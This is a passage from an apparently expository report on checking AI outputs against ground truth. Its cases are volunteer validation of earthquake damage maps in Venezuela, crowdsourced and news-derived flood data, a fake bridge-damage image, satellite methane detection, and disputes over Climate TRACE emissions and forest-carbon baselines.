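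An earlier study by the Microsoft lab, described by Manzini and colleagues, shows that the conversion can affect a model's score. After a tornado hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in 2023, the lab compared an AI damage map with 830 ground assessments. It tried two ways of reducing the inspectors' scale to "damaged" and "not damaged". For the same map, the model's average precision, a summary of its precision at different cut-offs, was 0.81 with one and 0.86 with the other.

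The same study assigned ground assessments to any mapped building within 20 metres, and could place only 830 of the 909 assessments. On a street of small houses, that distance can include the neighbours, so a correct report of a collapsed house could be matched to the intact house next door and counted as an error. Inspectors can avoid most of these mismatches by recording the map's identifier for each building, along with the date and the damage scale they used.

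## Comparing AI output with reports from the public

The public supplies two kinds of evidence about AI output. Volunteers anywhere in the world can judge the images that an AI model has labelled. They can get through thousands of places in a few days, but they see only what the image shows. Residents can report damage that satellites don't record, such as flooded cellars and cracked walls, but nobody directs where they look or makes sure they report what they find.

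### Volunteers and AI damage labels in Venezuela

After the June 2026 earthquakes, the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT), a charity that organises volunteer mapping, asked people to check AI damage labels on MapSwipe, an app for judging satellite images. HOT's dataset, *2026 Venezuela earthquake*, takes its labels from up to three sources: its own fAIr image model, the Microsoft lab's map and an experimental product based on Sentinel-1 radar. In La Guaira, fAIr put 3,244 of 18,430 buildings (18%) in one of its three damage classes.

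Volunteers judged small areas rather than single buildings. Software combined the flags from fAIr and Microsoft on a grid of hexagons, each covering about 2,000 square metres, and MapSwipe showed volunteers the hexagons that at least one of the two had flagged. HOT left out the radar flags because people can't easily confirm a radar change in an ordinary image. Several volunteers judged each hexagon as "damaged" or "not sure". Under HOT's *Validated damage areas*, a hexagon became confirmed damage if more than half of them chose "damaged", and otherwise stayed uncertain. HOT's data file records the number of votes for each hexagon, but its description of the method sets no minimum. An example project in MapSwipe's documentation specifies three votes.

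HOT's presentation *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response* says that 600 volunteers took part in the checking within four days. By 2 July, eight days after the earthquakes, they had finished La Guaira and were working on Caracas and two coastal towns. HOT's accounts do not give the share of hexagons that volunteers confirmed, so they provide no estimate of the AI labels' precision.

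Even a full count of the votes would not show how many of the AI's flags were false, because volunteers had no way to answer "undamaged". The "not sure" votes include people who couldn't tell and people who saw nothing wrong, so a flag that volunteers didn't confirm may still be correct. The votes also can't measure recall, since volunteers saw only what the AI had flagged. HOT could easily fix both problems by adding a "no damage" button and mixing in randomly chosen unflagged hexagons.

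Volunteers also had nothing to check where no AI map existed. One volunteer reported in the OpenStreetMap forum thread *Mapping to support the Venezuela earthquake response* that 42 of the 109 coastal places they tested early in the response lay outside every damage product they could find. HOT warns that the damage in Caracas is largely inside buildings or in weak ground floors, so volunteers could reject some of the model's false flags but couldn't find the damage it missed.

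For the same earthquake, the International Charter Space and Major Disasters' *Earthquake in Venezuela* (2026) lists a damage layer labelled "AI generated, Human validated". A relief planner could easily take this label to mean that a person had visited the buildings.

### How much the votes are worth

In *Exploring MapSwipe as a Crowdsourcing Tool for (Rapid) Damage Assessment*, Groß, Herfort and colleagues (2023) measured how well MapSwipe volunteers recognised damage in Les Cayes, Haiti, after the 2021 earthquake. Over seven days, 116 volunteers compared before-and-after images of 1,806 squares, each about 40 metres across. At least seven people judged each square, choosing "no damage", "damaged", "maybe damaged" or "bad imagery". The researchers then labelled every square themselves, with two people per square. They used a sharper version of the drone images and settled disagreements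 by discussion.

The volunteers' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, peaked at 0.63, compared with 0.90 or more on MapSwipe's usual task of finding buildings. The score was highest when a square counted as damaged if at least 35% of its voters said so, rather than a simple majority. With seven voters, the 35% rule requires three "damaged" votes and a majority requires four. One square in Les Cayes received three votes for "damaged", three for "maybe damaged" and one for "no damage". It counts as damaged under the 35% rule but would have stayed uncertain under the rule HOT used in Venezuela.

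The Venezuelan rule may still be right. A higher threshold raises precision but lowers recall, and the AI had already picked out areas where damage was more likely. But the right threshold depends on the images and on how common damage is, so to find it, HOT would need a sample of areas with trusted labels.

Groß and colleagues had hoped to use the Copernicus emergency service's map as their reference, but found it too unreliable. At the 35% threshold, volunteers marked 640 squares as damaged and Copernicus marked 88, with only 54 in common. Copernicus analysts worked from a satellite image with pixels about 50 centimetres wide, while the volunteers saw drone images with 16-centimetre pixels. No ground inspection supported either map or the researchers' own labels.

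### Estimating each volunteer's errors from the votes

Voting helps mainly because individual mistakes cancel out. If each volunteer is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of seven 97%. But in its lessons from Venezuela, HOT notes that many people can make the same mistake and that split votes are hard to interpret.

A method that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 helps with split votes. It estimates how reliable each voter is without anyone knowing the right answers, and gives better voters more weight. Dawid and Skene applied it to anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients. For damage votes, it works like this:

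1. Take the majority verdict on each area as a first guess at the truth.
2. For each volunteer, calculate how often they vote "damaged" on areas that the guess counts as damaged (the hit rate) and on areas it counts as undamaged (the false-alarm rate).
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each area is damaged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the verdicts, until the numbers stop changing.

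Step 3 starts with the odds of damage, which are the ratio of damaged to undamaged areas. Each "damaged" vote multiplies these odds by that volunteer's hit rate divided by their false-alarm rate, and each "undamaged" vote multiplies them by (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate).

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Carla vote on 1,000 areas:

| Votes for "damaged" | Areas | Majority verdict | Final probability of damage |
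|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 245 | Damaged | 99% |
| Ana and Ben only | 165 | Damaged | 98% |
| Carla and one of the others | 90 | Damaged | 60% |
| Ana alone or Ben alone | 90 | Undamaged | 40% |
| Carla alone | 165 | Undamaged | 2% |
| Nobody | 245 | Undamaged | 1% |

The majority voted "damaged" for 500 areas. Ana and Ben each voted "damaged" for 91% of those, and Carla for 67%. These rates overstate all three people's accuracy, because each person's own vote helped decide the majority. A second round lowers Carla's rate to 61%. The estimates settle at 90% for Ana and Ben, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and at 60% for Carla, with a false-alarm rate of 40%.

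When Ana votes "damaged", Ben votes "undamaged" and Carla sides with Ana, the odds of damage are 1 × (0.9/0.1) × (0.1/0.9) × (0.6/0.4), or 1.5, a probability of 60%. Ana's and Ben's votes cancel out, so the result depends only on Carla's, which is weak evidence. The method overturns none of the majority's verdicts here, but it identifies 180 areas where the verdict is little better than a guess, and these are the ones to send to an expert.

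The method estimates each person's reliability from how often they agree with the others. Ana and Ben give the same answer on 820 areas, but each matches Carla on only 580. If the three make errors independently, Carla must be the least reliable. But shared errors bias this method, as they do triple collocation. If Ana and Ben both mistake old rubble for earthquake damage, their agreement makes them look accurate, and the method gives Carla's answers less weight even though she is right. Fake accounts that always voted alike could gain influence for the same reason.

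The method also needs a record of who cast each vote, but HOT's public file for Venezuela gives only the totals for each hexagon. Each volunteer also has to judge enough areas for the method to estimate their error rates reliably.

### Flood reports from residents and drivers

People near a flood can report things that aren't visible in any image. *Examining data imbalance in crowdsourced reports for improving flash flood situational awareness* (Esparza, Farahmand and colleagues, 2023) studies such reports from 311, a telephone hotline for neighbourhood problems, and Waze, a navigation app in which drivers can mark flooded roads. It compares both with damage claims to FEMA after Tropical Storm Imelda (2019) in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, and Hurricane Ida (2021) in New York City.

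Waze and 311 reports often pointed to different places. One part of Harris County had many damage claims and a small cluster of 311 reports, but few Waze reports. Part of New York had many Waze reports, but few 311 reports or damage claims. This makes sense, since drivers report on roads and residents report on the streets and homes around them. When the researchers added complaints about drainage, debris and clean-up to the 311 flood reports, the data captured more of the affected parts of Harris County.

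Esparza and colleagues conclude that areas with more minority residents and more single-parent households are underrepresented. Their results are less consistent than that. For census tracts, which are districts of a few thousand people, these were the associations after allowing for population, damage claims and the other characteristics:

| Tracts with more... | 311, Imelda | Waze, Imelda | 311, Ida | Waze, Ida |
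|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-parent households | Fewer reports | Fewer reports | More reports | More reports |
| Minority residents | No clear link | No clear link | Fewer reports | No clear link |
| Poverty | More reports | More reports | No clear link | No clear link |

The link between reports and single-parent households reversed between the two storms. The link with poverty depended on the map scale. During Imelda, poorer tracts had more Waze reports, but poorer block groups, the smaller units within tracts, had fewer. The block-group result is weaker because FEMA gave locations only by tract, and the researchers divided each tract's claims among its block groups by area. Even for whole tracts, these factors together explained only 7–22% of the variation in reports. Reporting was uneven in both cities, but applying a correction from Houston to New York could make the map worse.

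Damage claims are an imperfect reference because someone has to file them. Esparza and colleagues suggest that areas with many reports but few claims may have had many residents without flood insurance. Households that neither called 311 nor filed a claim are missing from both datasets, so the comparison leaves out the people who are hardest to hear from.

### What silence means

A place may have no reports because nothing happened, because nobody saw what happened, or because nobody who saw it could or would report it. The more likely people would have been to report an event, the more strongly a lack of reports suggests that nothing happened.

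Suppose there is a 30% chance that a flood has reached ten homes in a neighbourhood. If each flooded household has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that none do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Hearing nothing cuts the probability of a flood from 30% to about 4%. If each household has only a 2% chance of reporting, all ten stay silent 82% of the time, and hearing nothing cuts the probability only to 26%. If the storm has brought down the phone network, silence is no evidence and the probability stays at 30%. The same applies to phone-based earthquake alerts, which need a connection even though they need no effort from the owner.

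The Venezuelan earthquakes had their epicentres in the states of Carabobo and Yaracuy, but most reporting came from La Guaira and Caracas. In *Pre-existing vulnerabilities, access constraints, and anticipated impact in earthquake-affected areas* (2026), the humanitarian analysis group ACAPS warned that serious impacts in Carabobo, Yaracuy, Falcón and Miranda might be going unreported because so little information was coming out. All the satellite-based sources that ACAPS compared ranked La Guaira as the worst affected, so the attention it received was justified. But an agency that found few public reports when checking an AI map of Carabobo would have had little reason to delete the map's flags.

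An analyst can treat areas without reports as unknown instead of undamaged. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time, Crowdsourcing-Enhanced Forecasting of Building Functionality During Urban Floods*, built a system for Fuzhou, China, that extracts signs of flooding from public posts. For zones without posts, it estimates the impact from neighbouring evidence and physics simulations of how floods spread. During Typhoon Haikui in 2023, its forecasts of how many buildings would become unusable over the next one to three hours had 73–80% less error than forecasts based on updated rainfall alone. This result comes from one storm in one city, but it suggests that even patchy reports can greatly improve forecasts when a model fills the gaps sensibly.

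### Floods extracted from the news

News articles are second-hand public reports, and Google has used them to build a global record of floods. *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes the dataset, which contains 2.6 million flood records from more than 150 countries since 2000. Software translates articles from 80 languages into English. The language model Gemini then separates reports of actual floods from warnings and policy discussions, works out the date from phrases such as "last Tuesday", and identifies the neighbourhood or street.

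People who reviewed a sample of the records found 60% accurate in both place and time, and 82% accurate enough to be useful, for instance because the record named the right district or fell within a day of the flood's reported peak. If the sample was representative, about 470,000 of the 2.6 million records are not usable. A conference abstract by the same team, Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues' *Groundsource* (2026), describes a version with about 800,000 events and an estimated precision of 75%, so anyone citing the dataset's accuracy should say which version they mean. ITU's *Google Groundsource*, a catalogue entry from the UN's telecommunications agency, repeats the 60% and 82% figures from Google's review without adding a second review.

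Groundsource contains 85–100% of the severe floods recorded between 2020 and 2026 by the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), which the United Nations and the European Commission run. Severe floods attract the most news coverage, so this figure is a poor guide to the share of small floods it captures. According to the abstract, the data are skewed towards recent years, populated places and countries with more news coverage. The number of records also grows with the amount of news online, so a rising count isn't evidence that floods are becoming more common.

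### Forecasts scored against the news

Google trained a flash-flood model on Groundsource and then scored it against the same dataset. It is a prediction model, not a language model. It uses weather data and local features such as terrain and urban density to predict whether a flash flood is likely within 24 hours in a square 20 kilometres across (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026, *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*).

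If a flood follows an alert but no newspaper covers it, Groundsource has no record and the alert counts as a false alarm. Suppose floods follow 60 of 100 alerts, and the news covers 40 of those floods. The model's precision is 60%, but it appears to be 40%. In another country with the same number of alerts and floods, but where the news covers only 15 of the floods, the model's precision would appear to be 15%. A map of precision by country therefore partly shows differences in news coverage.

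Google's researchers knew this and had people audit a random sample of 100 alerts from each continent. Zlydenko and Cohen report that many of the apparent false alarms were real floods, so the true precision is higher than the raw score. They don't say how many were real, although the audit could have produced a corrected figure. For example, if 40 of 100 alerts had matched a correct record, and auditors had found evidence of a flood for 25 of the other 60, precision would be 65%, with a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 74%. That estimate could still be too low, because auditors can't confirm a flood that doesn't appear in any source they search.

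For comparison, Zlydenko and Cohen scored the US National Weather Service's flash-flood warnings in the same way and found a precision of 44% and a recall of 22%. To do this, they had to convert the warnings, which forecasters issue for smaller areas and shorter times, to 20-kilometre squares and 24-hour periods. The scores therefore don't show how well the warnings serve the people who receive them.

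Using Groundsource as the reference means checking the flood model against the output of another AI system, Gemini. Some of Gemini's mistakes make the flood model look worse than it is. If Gemini dates a Tuesday flood to Wednesday, a correct alert for Tuesday counts as a false alarm, and the flood itself may count as missed.

Other mistakes could make the flood model look more accurate than it is. For example, Gemini might misread an article about a flood warning as a report of a flood. Forecasters probably issued the warning because they expected heavy rain, and the flood model may have raised an alert for the same reason, since it also uses weather forecasts. The false record would then make a false alarm count as a hit. Uneven news coverage could also inflate the model's score. If two towns flood equally often but only one has a newspaper, a model trained on Groundsource could learn to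 predict more floods in the town with the newspaper, and would score well for doing so.

Google avoided part of this problem by measuring recall against GDACS instead of Groundsource. But GDACS concentrates on severe floods, and the recall map leaves out countries with fewer than ten of them on record. Zlydenko and Cohen say that many African countries have little reference data beyond Groundsource, which makes the model hardest to check where official warnings are also often scarce. Water-level sensors in a few cities, or phone calls by local staff to check a random sample of alerts, would provide a reference independent of Gemini and the press.

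### Fabricated images

Some reports from the public are deliberately false. On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in north-west England, and a fake picture appeared on social media showing major damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30 and immediately stopped trains over the bridge, according to Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025). 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that the halt lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services.

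To stop the trains, Network Rail only had to think the picture might be real, so Misbar's description of it as having fallen for a hoax seems unfair. In *Railways*, a written answer to Parliament, the rail minister, Hendy (2025), said that staff had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a call from a member of the public. Their procedure is to slow or stop trains and send someone to inspect, while others check the report against train drivers' accounts, security cameras and sensors on the structure.

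Asking an AI tool whether a picture is real is a poor substitute for these checks. After a knife attack on a train near Huntingdon in November 2025, an AI-generated image of an injured man in a carriage circulated. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) found that the chatbot Grok had told users it appeared to be a genuine photo, and that Google Lens had called it a still from a BBC report.

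The quickest way to verify an image is usually to check when and where it was taken. A checker can search for earlier copies, which exposes old photographs passed off as new, and compare the landmarks, weather and light with the claimed location and time. This can take minutes, but it works less well on AI images, because a newly generated picture has no earlier copy and an AI-altered photograph of the claimed location will still show the correct landmarks.

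A second independent witness makes the evidence stronger, but a hundred accounts sharing one picture count as a single report. How long it takes to get a second report depends on who is nearby, and few people are looking at a railway bridge after midnight. Cameras and train drivers already on the line can provide evidence instead, but a flooded village may have neither.

A site visit answers most questions about visible damage, and in Lancaster the trains were moving again within about 90 minutes. Checking takes far longer after a large disaster. UNDP's *The power of data* describes how the agency used satellite images and AI to estimate 1.2 million tonnes of debris in Venezuela on 29 June 2026. By mid-July, field checks and sharper images had raised the estimate to 2.1 million tonnes.

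Fakes can also enter automated systems that can't send anyone to check. The Fuzhou system filters posts strictly but makes no allowance for error in those that pass, so a convincing fake could shift its forecast for a whole group of zones. A news site that reported an invented flood could add a false record to Groundsource. The MapSwipe volunteers in Venezuela were better protected because their images came from satellite companies rather than the public.

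## Checking climate estimates used in policy

Policymakers rely on some climate estimates that can be checked against physical measurements of, for example, methane escaping from a well or carbon dioxide passing through a chimney. They also rely on estimates that can't be checked this way, such as how much forest loggers would have cleared without a conservation project, or what the climate will be in 2080. AI prediction models now help to produce both kinds.

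### Finding a methane plume

Methane absorbs sunlight at particular infrared wavelengths. Some satellites carry hyperspectral instruments, which split the light reflected from the ground into hundreds of narrow channels. Ground beneath a methane plume looks slightly darker in the channels that cover those wavelengths. *Optimizing Methane Detection On Board Satellites* (2025) describes the usual way to detect plumes from this data. Software first reduces the channels to a single image that shows how strongly each pixel matches methane's signature. It then searches that image for plumes using a simple threshold or a machine-learning model.

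A plume's shape matters because some roofs and soils absorb light at similar wavelengths to methane. A threshold uses only a pixel's brightness in the methane image, whereas an image model can learn that real plumes start at a point and spread downwind.

To estimate how fast the source is leaking, analysts commonly use this formula:

emission rate = effective wind speed × plume mass / plume length

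The plume mass is the methane above the normal background, added up over all the plume's pixels. Suppose a plume holds 500 kilograms of methane, stretches 2,000 metres and drifts at 3 metres per second. The gas takes 667 seconds to travel that length, so a steady leak must have released 500 kilograms in that time. The leak rate is therefore 0.75 kilograms per second, or 2.7 tonnes per hour. If the wind was really 30% faster, at 3.9 metres per second, the leak was also 30% larger, at 3.5 tonnes per hour.

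Analysts rarely have wind measurements from the site of a leak, so they usually take the wind from a weather model and convert it to an effective speed that reflects how the plume spreads and mixes. If the mass is uncertain by 20% and the wind by 30%, and the two errors are independent, the emission rate is uncertain by about 36%. *HyGAS* (2026), an open platform that estimates emission rates from several satellites, is designed to carry such uncertainties through to the final figure.

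Converting the hourly rate into an annual total can introduce a larger error, because a single satellite image can't show how much of the year a leak runs. A leak of 2.7 tonnes per hour adds up to about 23,700 tonnes if it runs all year, but only 2,370 if it runs a tenth of the time.

### Releasing a known amount of gas

Methane estimates can be tested unusually well because researchers can create a leak of known size. They release metered gas while a satellite passes overhead, and teams estimate the rate from the satellite data without knowing the true value. Sometimes the researchers release no gas, so the test also catches teams that report plumes where there are none.

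In 2024, Sherwin and colleagues published a single-blind test of this kind covering nine satellite systems. When gas was flowing, the teams detected it 46 times and missed it 41 times. They reported no false plumes in 34 tests without gas, although by the rule of three the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%. Only 55% of the estimated rates fell within 50% of the metered value. The smallest leak a team detected was 0.03 tonnes per hour, but the teams knew where to look, which is easier than searching an oilfield.

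AI detectors can be scored on the same releases afterwards. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) ran its model, MAPL-EMIT, on images taken during seven controlled releases by EMIT, an instrument on the International Space Station. The model detected five. A sixth was visible in its methane image but fell below the threshold for reporting a plume. With only seven releases, a 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 29% to 96%. The model raised no false alarms at the release sites on other passes, but a few test sites can't represent all the roofs and soils that a global system has to scan.

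The study gives the strength of the releases as roughly 300 to 1,000 kilograms per hour for each metre per second of wind. This odd unit follows from the formula above. Dividing both sides by the wind speed gives

emission rate / effective wind speed = plume mass / plume length

A leak of 1,800 kilograms per hour in a 3-metre-per-second wind leaves as much gas in each metre of plume as a leak of 3,600 kilograms per hour in a 6-metre-per-second wind, so the two are about equally easy to detect, other things being equal. A detection limit is therefore incomplete without a wind speed, and emissions from a windy region can appear lower than they are.

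### What happens after a UN alert

The largest public user of these methods is the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs through its International Methane Emissions Observatory. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (2025) describes the plume-detection model that MARS now uses. MARS combines the model's output with human experts' judgement, notifies the people responsible for the source, and continues to monitor the site.

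Few alerts about methane leaks get a response. In October 2025, Reuters' *Super-warming methane gas is being tackled too slowly, UN says* (2025) reported a 12% response rate to 3,500 alerts about oil and gas leaks, up from 1% a year earlier. By July 2026 the rate was 13%, according to Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026). UNEP wants 80% by 2030, a level that only ten countries have reached. Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026) puts the total number of alerts at more than 5,000.

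The low response rate is mainly a problem for the climate, but it also makes the alerts harder to check. An operator who visits the equipment can say whether there was a leak, what caused it and how long it lasted. If only 13% respond, and better-run companies are more likely to reply, their replies are weak evidence about the other 87%. Operators' own figures can't make up for the missing replies either. According to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Méi schiedlech wéi Kuelendioxid* (2026), the UN said in October 2026 that methane from more than half of the world's oil and gas production still wasn't being properly measured.

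Satellites can also help to confirm a repair, but a single image showing no leak isn't enough, because the leak may have shrunk below the detection limit or may be intermittent. If a leak runs a third of the time, three randomly timed passes have a 30% chance of missing it. With ten passes, the chance is below 2%.

By November 2026, MARS had confirmed that operators or governments had dealt with 46 major sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). Dividing this number by the 5,000 alerts would not give a success rate, because one source can trigger many alerts. The five most recent sources represent 125,000 tonnes of methane, which UNEP equates to the annual emissions of nearly 2.5 million cars.

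That comparison depends on the time horizon. Tonne for tonne, methane warms the planet about 80 times as much as carbon dioxide over 20 years, but about 30 times as much over 100 years, because it breaks down sooner. If a typical car emits 4.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, 125,000 tonnes of methane is equivalent to the annual emissions of about 2.2 million cars on the 20-year horizon and 0.8 million on the 100-year one. UNEP's figure is close to the 20-year result. Either horizon is valid, but a ministry that compares methane cuts with other policies has to use the same one for both.

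### Power plants without a visible plume

Most carbon dioxide sources are harder to observe directly, so Climate TRACE usually infers their emissions from their activity. For power plants, it uses image models to detect the water vapour that rises from certain cooling towers and from the stacks of some pollution-control systems. The models were trained to link vapour to electricity output using data from plants in the United States, Europe and Australia that report their generation at least hourly.

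According to Lancellotti and colleagues, only 4% of the world's power plants have structures that produce such a signal, but these plants account for about 43% of the carbon dioxide from burning non-biomass fuels for power. Climate TRACE assumes that each of the other plants runs at the average capacity factor for its country and fuel.

Estimating emissions from the average share of capacity that plants use can give a good total but poor figures for each plant. For example, if one gas plant runs at 80% of capacity over a year and another of the same size runs at 5%, to meet peaks in demand, their average is 42.5%. Applying that average to both gives the right total, but the estimate for the first plant is 47% too low and the estimate for the second is 8.5 times its actual emissions.

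*Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* found this pattern in the United States. Its reference, Vulcan-power, draws on hourly data from monitors in the stacks or from records of fuel use. Besides the 65 AI estimates for 2019, the comparison covered 1,726 that relied on national averages:

| | AI estimates | National averages |
|---|---|---|
| Plants compared | 65 | 1,726 |
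| Climate TRACE total relative to Vulcan-power | 6% lower | 13% lower |
| Plants that agree within 20% | 43% | 9% |

AI did better here, but it mostly covered large plants, for which the two datasets agree more closely anyway. The comparison is also a reason to check how much of an "AI-based" dataset comes from AI. A city deciding which local plant to close first would need to know which method produced each figure, though this would matter less to someone adding up national emissions.

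### A dispute over city traffic

*Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and Dass, May 2026) reported a much larger disagreement about traffic emissions. It compared Climate TRACE's 2021 estimates for 260 US urban areas with those from Vulcan, which takes emissions reported by county and distributes them along roads. Climate TRACE's estimates were lower by an average of 70%.

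That figure is easy to misread because the researchers divided each difference by the average of the two estimates, not by Vulcan's estimate. If one estimate is 50 and the other is 100, the difference is 50% of the larger estimate but 67% of their average. Climate TRACE's total for the 260 areas was still 51% lower than Vulcan's.

Climate TRACE's image models estimate the daily traffic on each road from satellite pictures. Multiplying by the road's length gives the distance driven, and assumptions about the mix of vehicles and their fuel economy turn distance into emissions. The version that Gurney and colleagues tested also multiplied every traffic estimate by 0.3255, to match national emissions in the EDGAR inventory. They calculated what would happen without that factor:

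| 2021, 260 urban areas | Climate TRACE | Vulcan | Difference from Vulcan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billion miles driven, with the factor | 779 | 2,144 | −64% |
| Billion miles driven, without it | 2,393 | 2,144 | +12% |
| Million tonnes of carbon, with the factor | 113 | 233 | −51% |
| Million tonnes of carbon, without it | 348 | 233 | +50% |

In the paper's figures, the largest error came from a single multiplier that someone had added to make the results agree with another inventory. Before that adjustment, the AI's estimate of the distance driven was the most accurate part of the calculation, although the abstract lists biases in the machine-learning model among the causes. Climate TRACE also assumed too low a fuel economy for passenger cars, using 20.9 miles per gallon, while Vulcan's median in a similar comparison was 27.2. This raised Climate TRACE's emissions per mile and hid part of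 the shortfall in traffic.

Climate TRACE (2026) replied three days after publication that the study had used faulty data. A bug had affected only its city figures, from late March 2025 until it published corrected data in May, months before the researchers submitted their paper. Climate TRACE says its city estimates have since differed from Vulcan's by an average of 6–7%, and its county and national estimates are within 1.4%. It also complains that the researchers did not contact it about their results, while the researchers write in their paper that Climate TRACE did not answer several inquiries about its method.

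If the bug was as Climate TRACE describes, the 51% gap doesn't measure the accuracy of the data that cities use today. But Climate TRACE doesn't explain in its reply what the bug was. Removing only the 0.3255 factor would have left the totals 50% too high, so the correction must have changed something else too. The 6–7% figure also comes from Climate TRACE itself, which doesn't say whether overestimates and underestimates cancel out in it. Gurney and colleagues could settle most of this by repeating their comparison with the current data.

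### Whether the ranges hold

Of Climate TRACE's 260 urban estimates, 258 fell outside Vulcan's 95% range, which extends about 14% either side of Vulcan's estimate. Climate TRACE provides confidence or uncertainty information for its own estimates, but the comparison used Vulcan's ranges, so it doesn't show how often Climate TRACE's ranges contain the true value.

Measuring that coverage would be simple where plants have stack monitors, as long as the analyst used plants whose data weren't used to build the estimates. The result would apply best to countries with similar plants and monitoring. Lancellotti and colleagues report checking power-plant emissions estimates against direct measurements in the United States, Europe, Australia and India, but only a few other sectors can be checked this way.

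For some sectors, Climate TRACE takes a national emissions total from another inventory, such as EDGAR, and divides it among factories according to their size or output. The factory estimates necessarily add up to the original total, so a match between the two inventories is not evidence that either is right.

The rule for combining estimates may also push totals upwards. Climate TRACE keeps its own figure when its facilities' emissions add up to more than the national estimate. When they add up to less, it assumes it has missed some sources and uses the national estimate. This is reasonable if inventories mostly err by leaving sources out. But if two independent estimates were each right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10%, always choosing the higher one would overstate emissions by about 6% on average.

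The most important number for policy is often the change in emissions from one year to the next, which some recent figures can't show. Where the latest data are missing, Climate TRACE copies a facility's figure from the same month of an earlier year. A factory that installed cleaner equipment last spring could therefore appear not to have cut its emissions. Anyone using the dataset to judge a new policy should first check which figures are copied.

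### Forest carbon

Field crews can measure forest carbon on the ground, but only in small areas. They record the diameter and often the height of every tree in a plot, then estimate the biomass using equations based on trees that were felled and weighed. Roughly half of dry biomass is carbon, and each tonne of carbon corresponds to 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the carbon share is 47%, a hectare with 200 tonnes of biomass stores about 345 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

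An AI model can learn to predict biomass from satellite images, radar or laser measurements of tree height, using plots that crews have measured on the ground as labels, and then map a whole country. The map can be checked against plots kept out of the training data, but this can overstate its accuracy if the plots are clustered, because a held-out plot may lie just 200 metres from one used in training. Holding out whole regions better shows how accurate the map is where no crew has been.

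The size of the area also changes which errors matter. Suppose a biomass map has a random error of 30 tonnes per hectare and also underestimates every hectare by 15 tonnes. Such underestimates can occur in dense forest, where many satellite signals stop rising as biomass increases. If the random errors are independent, averaging over 10,000 hectares reduces them to 0.3 tonnes per hectare, but the bias stays at 15. Analysts could detect the bias with a random sample of plots and correct the total in the same way as a count of damaged buildings.

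Detecting gradual losses is harder than mapping the stock. If selective logging removes 6 tonnes of biomass from a hectare that holds 300, the change is only 2%, and an analyst has to detect it by subtracting one uncertain map from another. If each map has an independent error of 30 tonnes per hectare, the difference has an error of about 42 tonnes, seven times the loss. Clear-cutting is much easier to detect because it removes nearly all the biomass.

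### Baselines for carbon credits

A forest project that sells carbon credits claims that it prevented emissions. In simplified form, the calculation is:

credits = (hectares lost in the baseline − hectares actually lost) × carbon dioxide per hectare

The baseline is what would have happened without the project. Satellites can measure the hectares actually lost, and field plots can check the carbon dioxide per hectare, but no sensor can measure the baseline.

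The predicted forest loss without the project is often the most important of the three numbers. Suppose a developer predicts that a 100,000-hectare project area would lose 2% of its forest each year without the project. Satellites show a loss of 0.5%, so the developer claims to have saved 1,500 hectares, worth 517,500 credits at 345 tonnes per hectare. If only 0.8% would really have disappeared, the project saved 300 hectares and earned 103,500 credits. Four-fifths of the claimed credits would then represent no reduction, even though every satellite measurement was correct. A 10% error in the biomass map would change the number of credits by only 10%.

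Analysts can estimate the baseline from similar forests that have no project. They match forests on features such as earlier clearing, distance to roads and suitability for farming, then use the losses in the matched forests over the same years. This accounts for shocks that affect all the forests, such as a jump in beef prices, better than a forecast made before the project began. In 2023, West and colleagues applied this approach to 26 forest projects in six countries and found that most had not significantly reduced deforestation, and that the others had reduced it by much less than claimed.

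The comparison forests are still only a substitute for what would have happened without the project. A developer may have chosen a site because its owner never intended to clear it, and satellite images would not show this. Loggers may also move from the project into the comparison forests, which would raise the estimated baseline and make the project look better than it was.

A placebo test gives some idea of how large these errors are. Analysts pick forests that never had a project, pretend that one started in 2015, and predict the losses that followed. Since there was no project, the predictions should match the actual losses. If they typically miss by one percentage point a year, the 2% baseline in the example could plausibly be from 1% to 3%, and the area saved from 500 to 2,500 hectares. An AI model that predicts deforestation better than older methods could narrow this range, but it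 would have to pass the same test, and passing wouldn't prove that the project's own forest was typical of those tested.

### AI climate models

An AI climate model estimates statistics, such as the average summer temperature or how often heatwaves occur, not the weather on a particular day in 2080. Checking it against past climate therefore means comparing averages, variability and trends over decades, rather than comparing individual days as weather forecast scores do.

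Historical data provide few independent tests of long-term climate projections. A reanalysis covering 1979 to 2025 contains more than 17,000 days but fewer than five full decades, and only one warming trend. Developers can train a model on the earlier years and test it on the later ones, but the climate of the 2020s is much closer to that of the 1990s than a strongly warmed climate in 2080 would be.

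Some tests also give the model part of the answer. Developers often supply observed sea surface temperatures and let the AI simulate only the atmosphere. Because those temperatures already reflect much of the warming, a model can reproduce the rise in air temperature without being able to predict it. This is a fair test of the simulated atmosphere, but a projection for 2080 also needs an estimate of future ocean temperatures.

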